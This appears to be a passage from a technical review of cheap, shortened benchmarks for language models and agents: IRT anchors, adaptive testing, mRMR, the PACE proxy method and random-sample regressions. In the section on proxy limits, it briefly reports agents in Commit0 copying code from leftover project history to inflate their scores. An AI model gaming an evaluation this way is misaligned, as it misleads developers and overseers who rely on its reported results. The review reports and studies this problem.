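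IRT also improves the final estimate. Once the new model has answered the anchors, the forecaster can estimate its abilities and calculate its chance of success on every question it skipped. Averaging those chances with the answers it did give produces a second estimate of the full score. This estimate varies little from sample to sample, but it is biased if the IRT formula fits the model badly. The anchor estimate has the opposite problem. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore combine them:

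**final estimate = λ × anchor estimate + (1 − λ) × IRT estimate**

**λ = bias² / (bias² + variance)**

The bias term is the IRT estimate's error, measured on earlier models, and the variance term comes from the anchor estimate. By default, the anchor estimate's standard error is assumed to be half that of a random sample. For 100 anchors and a score of 60%, the variance is about 6 squared points. If the IRT estimate is typically off by 3 points, the squared bias is 9 and λ is 9/(9 + 6) = 0.6.

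The researchers tested this on 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using three quarters of them to choose the anchors and fit the IRT formula. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the average error on the remaining models was about 2 points, around half the error from random sampling for a model that scores 60%. In one random split, the error was within 4 points for every test model except a very weak one. The average error was also about 2 points when the test models were the newest of the 395, though none was released after January 2024.

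Scores are harder to estimate for unusual models. On 40 models specialised in fields such as programming, biology or finance, clustering by past answers became clearly less accurate, while clustering by IRT numbers lost only a little accuracy. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but solve hard ones, and they recommend regularly updating the anchors with results from newer models.

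### Choosing the most informative questions

Anchors are meant to represent the whole benchmark, including questions that nearly every model gets right. Such questions do little to tell models apart. IRT measures a question's usefulness by its Fisher information, which for a single ability is

**information = a² × P × (1 − P)**

where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. The information is highest at an even chance. With a = 2, it is 1 when P is 50% and only 0.19 when P is 95%. The information from separate questions adds up, and the variance of an unbiased ability estimate cannot be lower than 1 divided by the total. Twenty-five well-matched questions can therefore measure ability with a standard error of 0.2, which would take about 130 of the easy ones.

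In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used this measure to cut six benchmarks from a combined 28,632 questions to 858, based on answers from more than 5,000 models. They removed questions that were too easy or unrelated to the total score, then tried 10,000 random 350-question subsets of each benchmark and kept the best one. They fitted IRT to those questions, divided the range of ability into bands containing equal numbers of models, and picked the most informative question for each band. They then used a flexible regression to predict a model's full score from its estimated ability and its score on the short test.

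The 96 questions kept from MMLU predicted the full MMLU score with a root-mean-square error of 1.74 points. Adding the model's results on the other five short tests reduced the error to 1.43. The error averaged 1.24 points across the six benchmarks and was 0.58 for the overall average score.

These are the lowest errors of any method here, but few benchmarks have results from thousands of models. Many models on the leaderboard are also fine-tuned versions of one another. Kipnis and colleagues compare the extreme case to analysing a test taken by batches of clones. They held out a random tenth of the models, so most test models probably had close relatives among the models used for fitting. Scores for a new model family could be harder to predict.

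A short fixed test is also easy to train on. When the researchers fine-tuned three small models on the questions in one version of their test, scores on it rose by 6 to 8 points, but scores on a second version with different questions rose by at most about 3 points. An outside forecaster who publishes a list of 100 questions should keep another set in reserve.

### Letting each answer decide the next question

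A fixed test has to suit both weak and strong models. Computerised adaptive testing, long used in education, instead chooses questions for each test-taker. It starts with a rough estimate of a model's ability, gives the model the most informative question for that ability, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough. A model that answers correctly gets a harder question next. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this method to safety benchmarks.

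Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested the approach on snapshots of six models saved during training. They fitted a separate one-ability IRT formula for each of six benchmarks, using the answers of 102 other models. They did not report errors in score points, but one of their measures was how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another test of the same capability. With 10 questions, the predicted rank was off by an average of 10.1 places under adaptive testing and 20.0 under random sampling. With 500 questions, the average errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places, so adaptive testing helps most when the test is very short.

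They also measured how much scores jumped between successive snapshots, relative to the overall improvement during training. With about 100 questions, this variation was 6.1 for adaptive testing, 19.8 for random questions and 30.5 for the published *tinyBenchmarks* questions and estimator. A method with a low average error can therefore be a poor choice for tracking small changes in one model. This may be partly because a single anchor can represent many questions, so one changed answer shifts the estimate a lot.

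Under adaptive testing, the share of correct answers is a poor predictor. The method tries to select questions that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly, so strong and weak models may both get roughly half of them right. The forecaster has to use the model's estimated ability instead, or convert it into an expected score on the full benchmark. Adaptive testing is also slower than running a fixed set of questions in parallel, because the questions must be asked one after another.

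The number of questions needed varies too. When Hofmann and colleagues tested one model during its training and stopped each test at a fixed level of precision, the tests needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway. Their method works less well for models stronger than any used in the fitting, because it assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that no earlier model solved, so the test can't separate hard questions from nearly impossible ones. The IRT fit therefore needs frequent updates when it is used to forecast frontier models.

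*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing from one benchmark to many. The researchers ran 65 models on all 109,564 questions of 163 tasks and fitted an IRT formula with one general ability and three others. With several abilities, the information from a question is a matrix, and a large total amount of information does not guarantee good predictions. They therefore chose questions one at a time by V-optimality, as Ruan and colleagues did to choose reference models, but optimized for predictions on the target tasks.

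The researchers fitted the formula on 55 models, tested it on the other 10, and repeated this for 20 random divisions. The average error on 112 tasks that the test models had not taken was just under 7 points after 16 questions and under 6 after 128. Part of that error is unavoidable because they scored each target task on 128 random questions. Even someone who knew a model's true accuracy would miss such a score by up to about 3.5 points on average.

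The questions also differed greatly in cost. With GPT-4o, an average question about faulty data tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. When the researchers chose questions by their value per expected token, the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points fell from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing questions by low cost alone did not work well. The main analysis excludes reasoning models, whose long answers make costs harder to predict, although a preliminary check suggested that the results extend to them.

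### Selecting with few past answers, or none

All of these methods need earlier models' answers to each question, which don't exist for a new benchmark and may not be public for an established one. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) selects questions without them. GPT-4o rates, from 0 to 5, how much each question depends on each of 16 skills and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or social science. The method then clusters the questions by these ratings and runs one weighted anchor per cluster.

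A second estimate uses the new model's answers to the anchors. For each of the 16 ratings, a logistic regression fitted on the anchors predicts the chance of success from the rating, and the average of these regressions gives predictions for the questions the model was not given. The final estimate combines the two estimates using the same kind of weight as in *tinyBenchmarks*.

The table gives the average error, in points, on the 95 newest of the 395 leaderboard models. The IRT column is for the combined estimate from *tinyBenchmarks*, fitted on the other 300 models. The "Lite" version replaces GPT-4o's ratings with those of a small network trained to imitate them.

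| Questions run (of 28,659) | Random | Anchors with IRT | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 72 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| About 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| About 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| About 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Scales++ has a clear advantage over random questions only in the smallest test. Most of these figures have a standard error of 0.2 or 0.3, so the differences between the better methods in the middle rows are too small to rank them. But Scales++ gets these results from 16 ratings per question, while the IRT method needs 300 models' answers to every question.

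Bean and colleagues also tried their method on Humanity's Last Exam, which had no public question-level results. On six frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the 1% of questions their method selected gave an average error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random questions. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2. Six models is a small sample, but the result suggests that GPT-4o's ratings can be useful even for questions that are too hard for it to answer.

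A forecaster with answers from a few dozen models has another option. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, treat each question as a possible predictor of the full score. They select questions with mRMR, short for "minimum redundancy maximum relevance". The method starts with the question most closely related to the full score among the earlier models, and then repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

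**relevance to the full score / average redundancy with the questions already chosen**

mRMR measures both relevance and redundancy by mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This use of mutual information differs from the rule that Smola tested. Suppose one candidate has a relevance of 0.30 and a redundancy of 0.25, and another has 0.24 and 0.12. The ratios of relevance to redundancy are 1.2 and 2.0, so mRMR selects the second candidate, although it is less relevant.

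A regression learns to predict a model's full benchmark score from its answers to the chosen questions, so those questions don't have to be representative of the benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, which keeps the weights small and can take into account whether a model gets particular pairs of questions right. Much of the gain comes from the regression, which also improves other selection methods. Even a regression fitted to randomly chosen questions is a strong competitor.

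The researchers tried the method with 15, 30 and 50 earlier models, running 5% to 15% of each benchmark. With 30 or 50 models, it had the lowest errors and the most accurate rankings on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. With very few models, the IRT method had lower errors. For the science test ARC-C, they report a root-mean-square error of 0.6 points, compared with 4.0 for random sampling. But that figure is for the models used to fit the regression, so it can't be used to estimate the error on new ones. The tests are also longer than the others described here, since 5% of a benchmark the size of MMLU is about 700 questions.

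The regression pulls estimates towards the middle, making them too high for very weak models and too low for very strong ones. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the selected questions for models much better or worse than those used to fit the regression. In their test of predicting stronger models from weaker ones, a different method did better than mRMR. mRMR is therefore more suitable for tracking versions of a model during development than for measuring a new frontier model.

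### How small a difference a short test can detect

An average error of 2 points is at least as large as the gap between many of the models a developer wants to compare. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models must be for a short test to rank them reliably. They grouped pairs of models by the difference in their scores on the full benchmark and calculated how often the short test ordered the pairs in each group correctly. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest difference at which it does so at least 80% of the time.

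The standard error gives a rough estimate of the minimum detectable difference. If the errors are normally distributed, a test ranks a pair of models correctly 80% of the time when the true gap is 0.84 times the standard deviation of the error in the measured gap. Two models that score about 60% on 100 random questions each have a standard error of 4.9 points. If they take the same questions and their answers have a correlation of, say, 0.5, half of the error variance cancels out. The error in the gap then has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so the minimum detectable difference is about 4.1 points.

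Yauney and colleagues used results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 on three other benchmarks, and averaged over 50 random divisions of the models and questions. With 10 questions, Anchor Points detected the smallest differences on all four benchmarks: 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and 6.5 on GPQA. Anchor Points is an earlier clustering method by Vivek and colleagues that uses the models' confidence in the right answer. The other methods did much worse. On MMLU, the smallest detectable difference was 12.5 points with the selection method from *tinyBenchmarks* and 20 with random questions.

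Longer tests narrow the gap between the question-selection methods. On BIG-Bench Hard, the minimum detectable difference for the *tinyBenchmarks* selection fell from 16 points with 10 questions to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. On MMLU, it was 2 points with 500 questions, the same as for random sampling. On the three larger benchmarks, random sampling was competitive with the other methods at about 250 questions or more.

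Models of the same size are harder to tell apart. The researchers compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, where most scored between 27% and 40%. With 25 questions, no method could reliably detect a difference smaller than 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were no further apart than that. With 1,000 questions, most methods could detect a difference of 2 points, but 21% of the pairs were still too close to distinguish.

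A lower average error does not guarantee a better ranking, because an error that all models share leaves their order unchanged. With 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points had a higher average error than random sampling but could detect smaller differences between models.

### How noise flattens the fitted slope

A forecaster does more with a short test than rank models. The scores go into a regression, where noise in a predictor has a systematic effect. Suppose the target score rises by s points for each point of the true predictor score x, but the forecaster sees only the measured score w = x + u, where u is independent noise. The noise widens the spread of the measured scores without changing how they vary together with the target, so for a large set of reference models

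**fitted slope = Cov(w, y) / Var(w) = s × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))**

With 100 random questions, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.9 points and a variance of 24. If the reference models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the fitted line is about 0.90 times as steep as it should be (225/249). If their standard deviation is only 5 points, the line is about half as steep as it should be (25/49, or about 0.51).

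Suppose a group of similar models averages 60 points on the predictor and 40 on the target, with a true slope of 1. A new model that scores 70 on the full predictor should be forecast to score 50 on the target. The flattened line gives about 45, while the line for a varied group with the same averages would give 49.

The flatter slope is appropriate if the new model takes the same kind of short test and is a typical member of the group, since part of an unusually high measured score is luck. But R² shrinks by the same factor as the slope, so a predictor that would explain 80% of the target's variance if measured in full explains 72% in the varied group and only 41% among the similar models. The flatter slope also makes the forecast too low for a new model that really is stronger than the reference models.

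Using full public scores for the reference models corrects the slope but does not reduce the noise in the new model's own score. With a slope of 1, a short test adds an error of 4.9 points to the forecast. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, running the short test is hardly better than skipping it and assuming the new model has an average score. A short test can therefore be accurate enough to rank a varied set of models but too noisy for a fit among similar ones.

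The factors depend on how the forecaster chooses the questions. The table assumes scores near 60%, and the second row again uses an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between any two models' answers.

| Short test | Noise that flattens the slope | Factor at a spread of 15 points | Factor at a spread of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random questions, drawn anew for each model | 4.9 points | 0.90 | 0.51 |
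| The same 100 random questions for every model | 3.5 points | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 100 selected questions with half the error | 2.4 points | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 random questions, drawn anew for each model | 1.5 points | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Giving every model the same questions helps because an error that all models share moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. That shift doesn't affect the forecast as long as the new model answers those questions too.

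Selected questions help if they reduce the error for the models in the fit. The third row uses the default assumption in *tinyBenchmarks*, and its noise is about what an average error of 2 points would produce. The MMLU questions in *metabench*, with an error of 1.74 points, would give a factor of 0.89 even at a spread of 5 points. But both error figures come from varied groups of models, and selection may help less among similar ones.

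When a method ends with a regression, as mRMR does, an ideal estimate already pulls each predictor score towards the average by the right amount. The slope fitted to these estimates is therefore not flattened further and does not need correcting for noise. Forecasts for exceptional models are still biased, because their predictor scores are also pulled towards the average.

The formula also gives the number of questions a fit needs. To keep the factor at 0.90 with independent random draws, a group with a spread of 15 points needs about 96 questions, and a group with a spread of 5 points needs about 860. If selecting questions halved the error, the second group would need about 215. Yauney and colleagues found random questions competitive with selected ones at close to that length, so a forecaster comparing similar models should probably plan for more than 215 questions.

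## The case for cheap questions in place of expensive agent tests

Shortening a benchmark saves the most when it has thousands of questions, but agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks. Hugging Face's survey of evaluation costs reports how much researchers have saved by cutting tests while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. They saved up to 100 to 200 times on static tests, where a model answers each question in one go, but only 2 to 3.5 times on agent tests. PACE avoids this limit by predicting a model's agent score from about a hundred questions in other, cheaper benchmarks.

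### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Part of the contrast comes from test size. A hundredfold cut to MMLU leaves about 140 questions. The same cut to CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of 45 research papers, would leave less than half a task. The filter described below keeps between 15 and 95 tasks per benchmark, no more than the roughly 100 questions in the short versions of MMLU. Agent tests therefore don't seem to need more items than static ones, but each item is a long and costly run.

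Those runs are also noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two scaffolds and two randomness settings. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied with the randomness setting at zero. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications, because runs can diverge at more points.

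Running fewer tasks increases this noise. If the run-to-run standard deviation of a score is 1.5 points on 500 tasks, it is about 3.4 points on a random 100 of them. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) measured standard deviations from 0.87 points on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to 4.00 points on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. A forecaster can reduce the noise by repeating each task and averaging the results, but the repeats use up the money saved by running fewer tasks.

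### The mid-difficulty filter

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes shortening an agent test by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, where an agent is a model together with its scaffold. A task at either end of this range is still 84% as informative as one with a 50% pass rate, as measured by Fisher information from item response theory.

Ndzomga tested the filter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with results from 101 agents, and on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with 13 to 38 agents each. On seven of the eight benchmarks, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The average rank correlation with the full test was 0.95 when he held out one agent at a time and 0.93 when he held out all agents with the same scaffold. The filter failed on SciCode, a scientific programming test, because only four of its 65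 tasks fell within the band. A developer also needs to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark before using the filter, and about 15 for a stable selection.

These correlations probably overstate how well the filter works. The selected tasks also count towards the full score, and both scores come from the same runs, so the test doesn't show whether a fresh run on the shorter set would give the same ranking. On Terminal-Bench, random sets of the same size did as well as the filter on average, with a correlation of 0.98. The filter helped more on CORE-Bench Hard, where its correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.78 for random sets.

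The filter is less suited to predicting scores. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the average R² fell from 0.90 for a held-out agent to 0.65 for a held-out scaffold. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting rankings or using a regression to convert results on the selected tasks into full-benchmark scores.

In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) tested estimates made without that conversion. They selected the fifth of tasks with pass rates closest to 50% and used an agent's success rate on those tasks as the agent's estimated score. On SWE-bench Verified, the median error was 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 for random tasks. The typical agent in their data solves 73% of that benchmark, so tasks that only half of the agents solve give an estimate that is too low. On GAIA, where the typical agent solves about half of the tasks, choosing tasks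 with pass rates near 50% gave an error of 5.0 points, compared with 5.9 for random tasks.

The paper's best method for SWE-bench Verified needs no past results. It groups tasks by features such as the software project and the length of the description, then takes one from each group in turn. With 100 of the 500 tasks, its median error was 1.8 points, and the cost of testing GPT-5.2 Codex fell from $225 to $47. A forecaster who can accept an error of 2 or 3 points could therefore cut the cost of a long agent benchmark to about a fifth.

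### How PACE selects its questions

Song and colleagues wanted a much larger saving. They used 14 models and a pool of 44,238 candidate questions from 19 non-agent benchmarks. The targets were GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (whose bug reports include images) and SWT-Bench (where an agent writes tests that fail before a bug is fixed and pass afterwards). All target scores came from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs every model in the same agent framework (OpenHands, 2026).

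Fitting one regression on all the candidate questions and keeping those with the largest weights would be the most direct approach, but an unreliable one. With 13 models for fitting and 44,238 weights, infinitely many sets of weights can match the known scores exactly, and most would predict a new model's scores poorly. Song and colleagues tried two regressions that penalise large weights, Lasso and ridge. Lasso, which sets most weights to zero, had an average error of 0.5 points on the models used for fitting and 5.7 points on held-out models.

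PACE therefore rates each question separately and fits a regression only after selecting about 100. It uses two signals:

**relevance of question i = |rank correlation between the models' results on i and their target scores|**

**leverage of question i = V(1, i)² + V(2, i)² + … + V(k, i)²**

The leverage comes from a singular value decomposition, which approximates the table of models and questions as a sum of k patterns. V(c, i) is the weight of question i in pattern c. A high-leverage question contributes a lot to the main patterns in the whole pool, regardless of the target.

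PACE selects a "local" set of questions with the highest relevance and a "global" set of questions with the highest product of relevance and leverage. Suppose question A has a relevance of 0.9 and a leverage of 0.13, and question B has a relevance of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.37. A ranks higher for the local set, but B ranks higher for the global set because its product is 0.19 and A's is 0.12. If the two sets overlap, PACE adds questions until it has 100 different ones.

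For each set, PACE condenses a model's answers into a few coordinates and uses a penalised linear regression to predict the target score. It then combines the two predictions:

**final prediction = λ × local prediction + (1 − λ) × global prediction**

Song and colleagues used validation on held-out models to choose λ and decide how to divide the 100 places. To predict which of two models is stronger, they fitted a separate logistic regression to the differences between the models' answers.

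The printed formula for the global coordinates uses the new model's results on every candidate question, although the paper states that a new model is tested on only the 100 selected ones. This matters for anyone repeating the method, because the claimed savings require testing the new model on only those 100 questions.

### Resampling the target tasks

A target score based on a few hundred tasks is uncertain. Song and colleagues therefore drew 300 new samples of tasks for each target, allowing the same task to appear more than once. They recalculated every reference model's score on each sample and fitted the regression to all 300 versions. Without this step, the average error rose from 3.8 to 4.6 points and the average rank correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

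The size of this effect is surprising. For any one model, the squared errors add up to

**300 × (prediction − average of the 300 scores)² + a constant**

The average of the 300 scores is almost the same as the original score, so resampling barely changes an ordinary least-squares fit. But it makes a fixed penalty on the weights 300 times weaker relative to the data. The improvement may therefore come from the penalty or its tuning, and a forecaster could check whether a weaker penalty works as well without resampling. Resampling has a clearer purpose in the pairwise regression, where two models with similar scores switch order in some samples, so the regression doesn't treat a doubtful order as certain.

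### Results on held-out models

In their leave-one-out test, Song and colleagues repeated both the selection and the fitting for each held-out model. The table shows the results with 100 questions. The last two columns give the errors of the regressions that select and predict in one step.

| Target | PACE: mean absolute error | PACE: rank correlation | PACE: pairs in the right order | Ridge: error | Lasso: error |
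|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% | 7.1 points | 8.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% | 8.0 points | 7.8 points |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% | 5.2 points | 5.7 points |

The paper's headline averages are an error under 4 points, a rank correlation above 0.80 and a ranking accuracy of around 85%. But the error is above 5 points on two of the four targets, and the rank correlation is below 0.80 on two.

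PACE's error of 3.8 points on a 100-point scale is also much less impressive than it sounds when the models' scores are close together. With its strongest penalty, Lasso had an average rank correlation of zero, yet its average error was only 7.5 points. PACE roughly halves that error, which is a useful improvement.

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case. On a February 2026 leaderboard that used a different agent framework, reproduced by the software developer Willison, the top eight models scored between 71.4% and 76.8%. Seven of them are among PACE's 14 models. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by 1.7 points on average, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. PACE's error of 2.1 points may therefore be close to the best possible.

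The savings are easier to confirm. Song and colleagues found that PACE was about 100 times cheaper than running random tasks from the target benchmark at equal accuracy. Based on their prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 100 questions selected for SWE-bench Verified cost a little over a dollar, about as much as one task from that benchmark. Asgari and colleagues used 100 real tasks and had errors of 1.8 to 3.3 points, similar to PACE's, which is consistent with the claimed ratio. The ratio excludes the cost of running the reference models on the whole pool of questions.

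Most of the accuracy comes from the first few questions. The average error was 4.0 points with 25 questions and fell to its lowest, 3.3 points, with 400. Differences this small are hard to interpret with 14 models, but the pattern suggests that PACE mainly measures a few broad capabilities.

The selected questions also make a purely skill-based explanation doubtful. For GAIA, 37 come from PlanBench, which tests planning, and 26 from IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. A web-research task plausibly requires both skills. But 63 of the 100 questions for SWE-bench Verified come from two visual benchmarks, even though SWE-bench Verified contains only text. Song and colleagues explain that visual questions separate frontier models sharply, while most of the 14 models can already handle the coding questions. The visual questions may also partly identify the type of model,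 since several of the open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, accept only text. If the pool's text-only models tend to be weaker agents, PACE could underestimate a new text-only model that is excellent at fixing bugs.

### How much 14 models can show

With so few models, some questions will look relevant by luck. Suppose six of the 13 models used for selection answer a question correctly. There are 1,716 possible groups of six, and two of them, the top six and the bottom six on the target, give the strongest possible correlation. If each of the 44,238 candidate questions were answered correctly by six models, with no relation to the target, about 52 would still have that correlation by chance, enough to fill half of the places. The leave-one-out test does measure the harm from such choices, since the held-out model plays no part in the selection.

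Song and colleagues acknowledge that 14 models are few for 100 predictors. They argue that the penalty partly compensates, that the weights are meaningful only in combination, and that selection should improve as more models take the tests. Condensing the answers into a few coordinates also helps, because it leaves the regression fewer weights to estimate. But their main results have no error bars. For 14 models, a rough 95% interval around a rank correlation of 0.67 runs from 0.2 to 0.9, so even the differences between targets are uncertain.

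PACE's tuning may make its results look better than they are. The method has several adjustable settings, including λ, the split between the two sets, the number of patterns and the penalty. Song and colleagues say they chose these by held-out validation, but they do not specify whether they used a further split within each group of 13. If the same 14 held-out results guided both the tuning and the final assessment, the reported errors are too low. The comparison with Lasso and ridge is less affected, because Song and colleagues report choosing the penalties for those methods to minimise the held-out error.

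The test also usually leaves models closely related to the held-out one in the training data. Eleven of the 14 models have at least one other from the same developer in the pool (for example, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, or MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5). Song and colleagues warn that errors may rise for a different architecture or training method, and they recommend updating the reference models regularly. Holding out all of a developer's models at once would test this more directly, but they did not do that.

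Forecasting newer models' scores from these 14 would be a harder test. A June 2026 snapshot of the OpenHands Index on Hugging Face includes Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which both have higher average scores than any of the 14.

All four targets use the same agent framework, OpenHands, so PACE predicts how a model will perform in that framework. Song and colleagues leave other frameworks to future work. Ndzomga's results suggest that agent rankings would carry over to another framework better than scores would, though he tested shortened agent benchmarks rather than questions from other tests.

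### What a proxy score cannot show

Answers to short questions give no direct evidence about failures that develop over a long run. An agent may misread an early result, build on the mistake for an hour and never recover. PACE can predict such failures only to the extent that they correlated with wrong answers to short questions among the reference models. If a new model answers short questions as well as the reference models but loses track of its work more often, its forecast will be too high.

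PACE also leaves out Commit0, the benchmark in the OpenHands Index where this matters most, though it predicts the other four. In Commit0, agents have to rebuild large parts of a software project from scratch. Michelini and Neubig report in *The OpenHands Index* that many models do well on SWE-bench, but that Claude and GPT models stand out on these long projects. So even an accurate forecast of SWE-bench Verified scores is a poor guide to how models differ on longer work.

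Commit0 also shows why the record of a run can matter more than its score. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports that the original set-up left each project's history available, so agents could copy the code they were supposed to write. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University discovered the problem by analysing what the agents did in each run. After the maintainers fixed it, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and GPT-5.2 Codex's from 62.5% to 50.0%. A proxy fitted to the original scores would have predicted the inflated results, and no set of short questions would have revealed the copying.

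A predicted average also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, an agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs the last figure, which requires repeated runs.

Cheap tests could come closer to measuring these qualities if researchers designed them for the purpose. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* uses simple, automatically generated tasks to measure persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and then predicts SWE-bench results from them. Its preliminary results suggest that some of these tasks are unusually good predictors. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PACE cannot recover a capability that none of its source benchmarks measures, and adding such tasks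 to its pool would address that limit.

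## Whether careful selection beats a random sample, and whether it lasts

Greedy probes, facility location, mRMR and PACE all assume that it is worth choosing which tests or questions a new model takes. The forecaster needs past results to choose them, may be misled by chance patterns in those results, and has to choose again as models change. A random set avoids these problems, so careful selection has to beat it by enough to justify the extra work, and has to keep doing so for models released later.

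### Random questions with a regression

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a benchmark score from a few questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with question-level results for at least 84 models. In each of 100 trials, they randomly chose three quarters of the models as reference models, then used each method to estimate every remaining model's score on the whole benchmark from its answers to only 50 questions. They measured each method's average absolute error.

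The simplest method estimates a model's benchmark score as its share of correct answers on 50 random questions. For a model that scores 60% on a long benchmark, this estimate is off by about 5.5 points on average. Each of the other ten methods did better on more than half of the 19 benchmarks. The table shows how much three of them reduced the error, averaged over all 19 benchmarks.

| How the method picks 50 questions | How it estimates the full score | Reduction in error |
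|---|---|---|
| At random | Ridge regression fitted on the reference models | 37.2% |
| Best of 10,000 random sets in cross-validation | Ridge regression fitted on the reference models | 42.1% |
| Clustering, as in *tinyBenchmarks* | Anchors combined with item response theory | 29.9% |

The method in the first row differs from the simplest one only in its regression, which would cut an error of 5.5 points to about 3.5. Searching through 10,000 sets of questions increased the reduction in error by only five more percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from learning how a model's answers relate to its full score, and little from the choice of questions.

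Bowyer and colleagues agree about the regression but not about the selection. On results from two leaderboards, which Zhang and colleagues had processed, mRMR had lower errors than both random methods with 30 or 50 reference models. A developer with question-level results from at least 30 models can therefore gain something from selection, but should fit the regression first.

### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

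These comparisons drew the reference models and the new models from the same pool. Zhang and colleagues also tried a harder split, using the weaker models as references and the best models as targets. Most of the methods then failed to beat the plain average of 50 random answers, and none of the earlier methods beat it consistently. The abstract of the conference version of *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* makes the slightly weaker claim that few methods beat the plain average.

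On ImageNet, a test of image classification, using a regression with random questions more than halved the error of the plain average when the reference models covered the full range of accuracy. When all the reference models scored below 80%, the regression still helped for targets of similar strength, but its estimates became much worse for stronger targets.

A score on 50 questions is noisy, so the regression pulls it towards the average of the reference models, which explains both results. Suppose those models average 45% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The noise in a 50-question score has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the regression keeps about two thirds of any distance from the average. For a typical model, this removes more noise than it adds bias. But a new model that scores 80% on both the sample and the full benchmark gets an estimate of about 68%.

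Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each new model's answers matched those of the reference models. Methods that learn from reference models had smaller errors when the match was closer. The error of the plain average did not depend on how close the match was.

This is a serious objection for anyone evaluating frontier models, though the test is harsher than most real cases. Splitting the models by rank removes every strong reference model, but the developer of a new frontier model can usually include the previous frontier models in the fit, so the new model is closer in ability to the reference models. The plain average is a safe alternative only for someone who runs part of the target benchmark. A forecaster who predicts an agent score from other tests has no unbiased estimate to fall back on when the regression fails.

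### A correction that still works for stronger models

Zhang and colleagues propose an estimator based on augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which statisticians use when some results are missing. It fits a separate ridge regression for each new model. The examples in this regression are the questions that the model has answered, and the inputs for each question are the reference models' results on it. The regression then predicts the new model's result on every question in the benchmark. If the benchmark has N questions and the model has answered n of them, the estimate is

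**score on the n questions + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the n questions)**

(The paper writes the factor as 1/(1 + n/(N − n)), which is equal to 1 − n/N.)

Suppose a model correctly answers 30 of 50 questions drawn at random from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 60% on those 50 questions and 55% on the other 950, because the reference models scored higher on the 50 than on the rest. The estimate is 60 + 0.95 × (55 − 60), or about 55%.

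If the reference models' results don't help predict the new model's, the regression predicts about the same average for both groups of questions, and the estimate stays close to 60%. The method helps only if the same questions tend to be hard for the new model and the reference models, but it doesn't assume that the models are about equally strong. With enough questions, the estimate converges on the true score, which the other learned methods do not guarantee.

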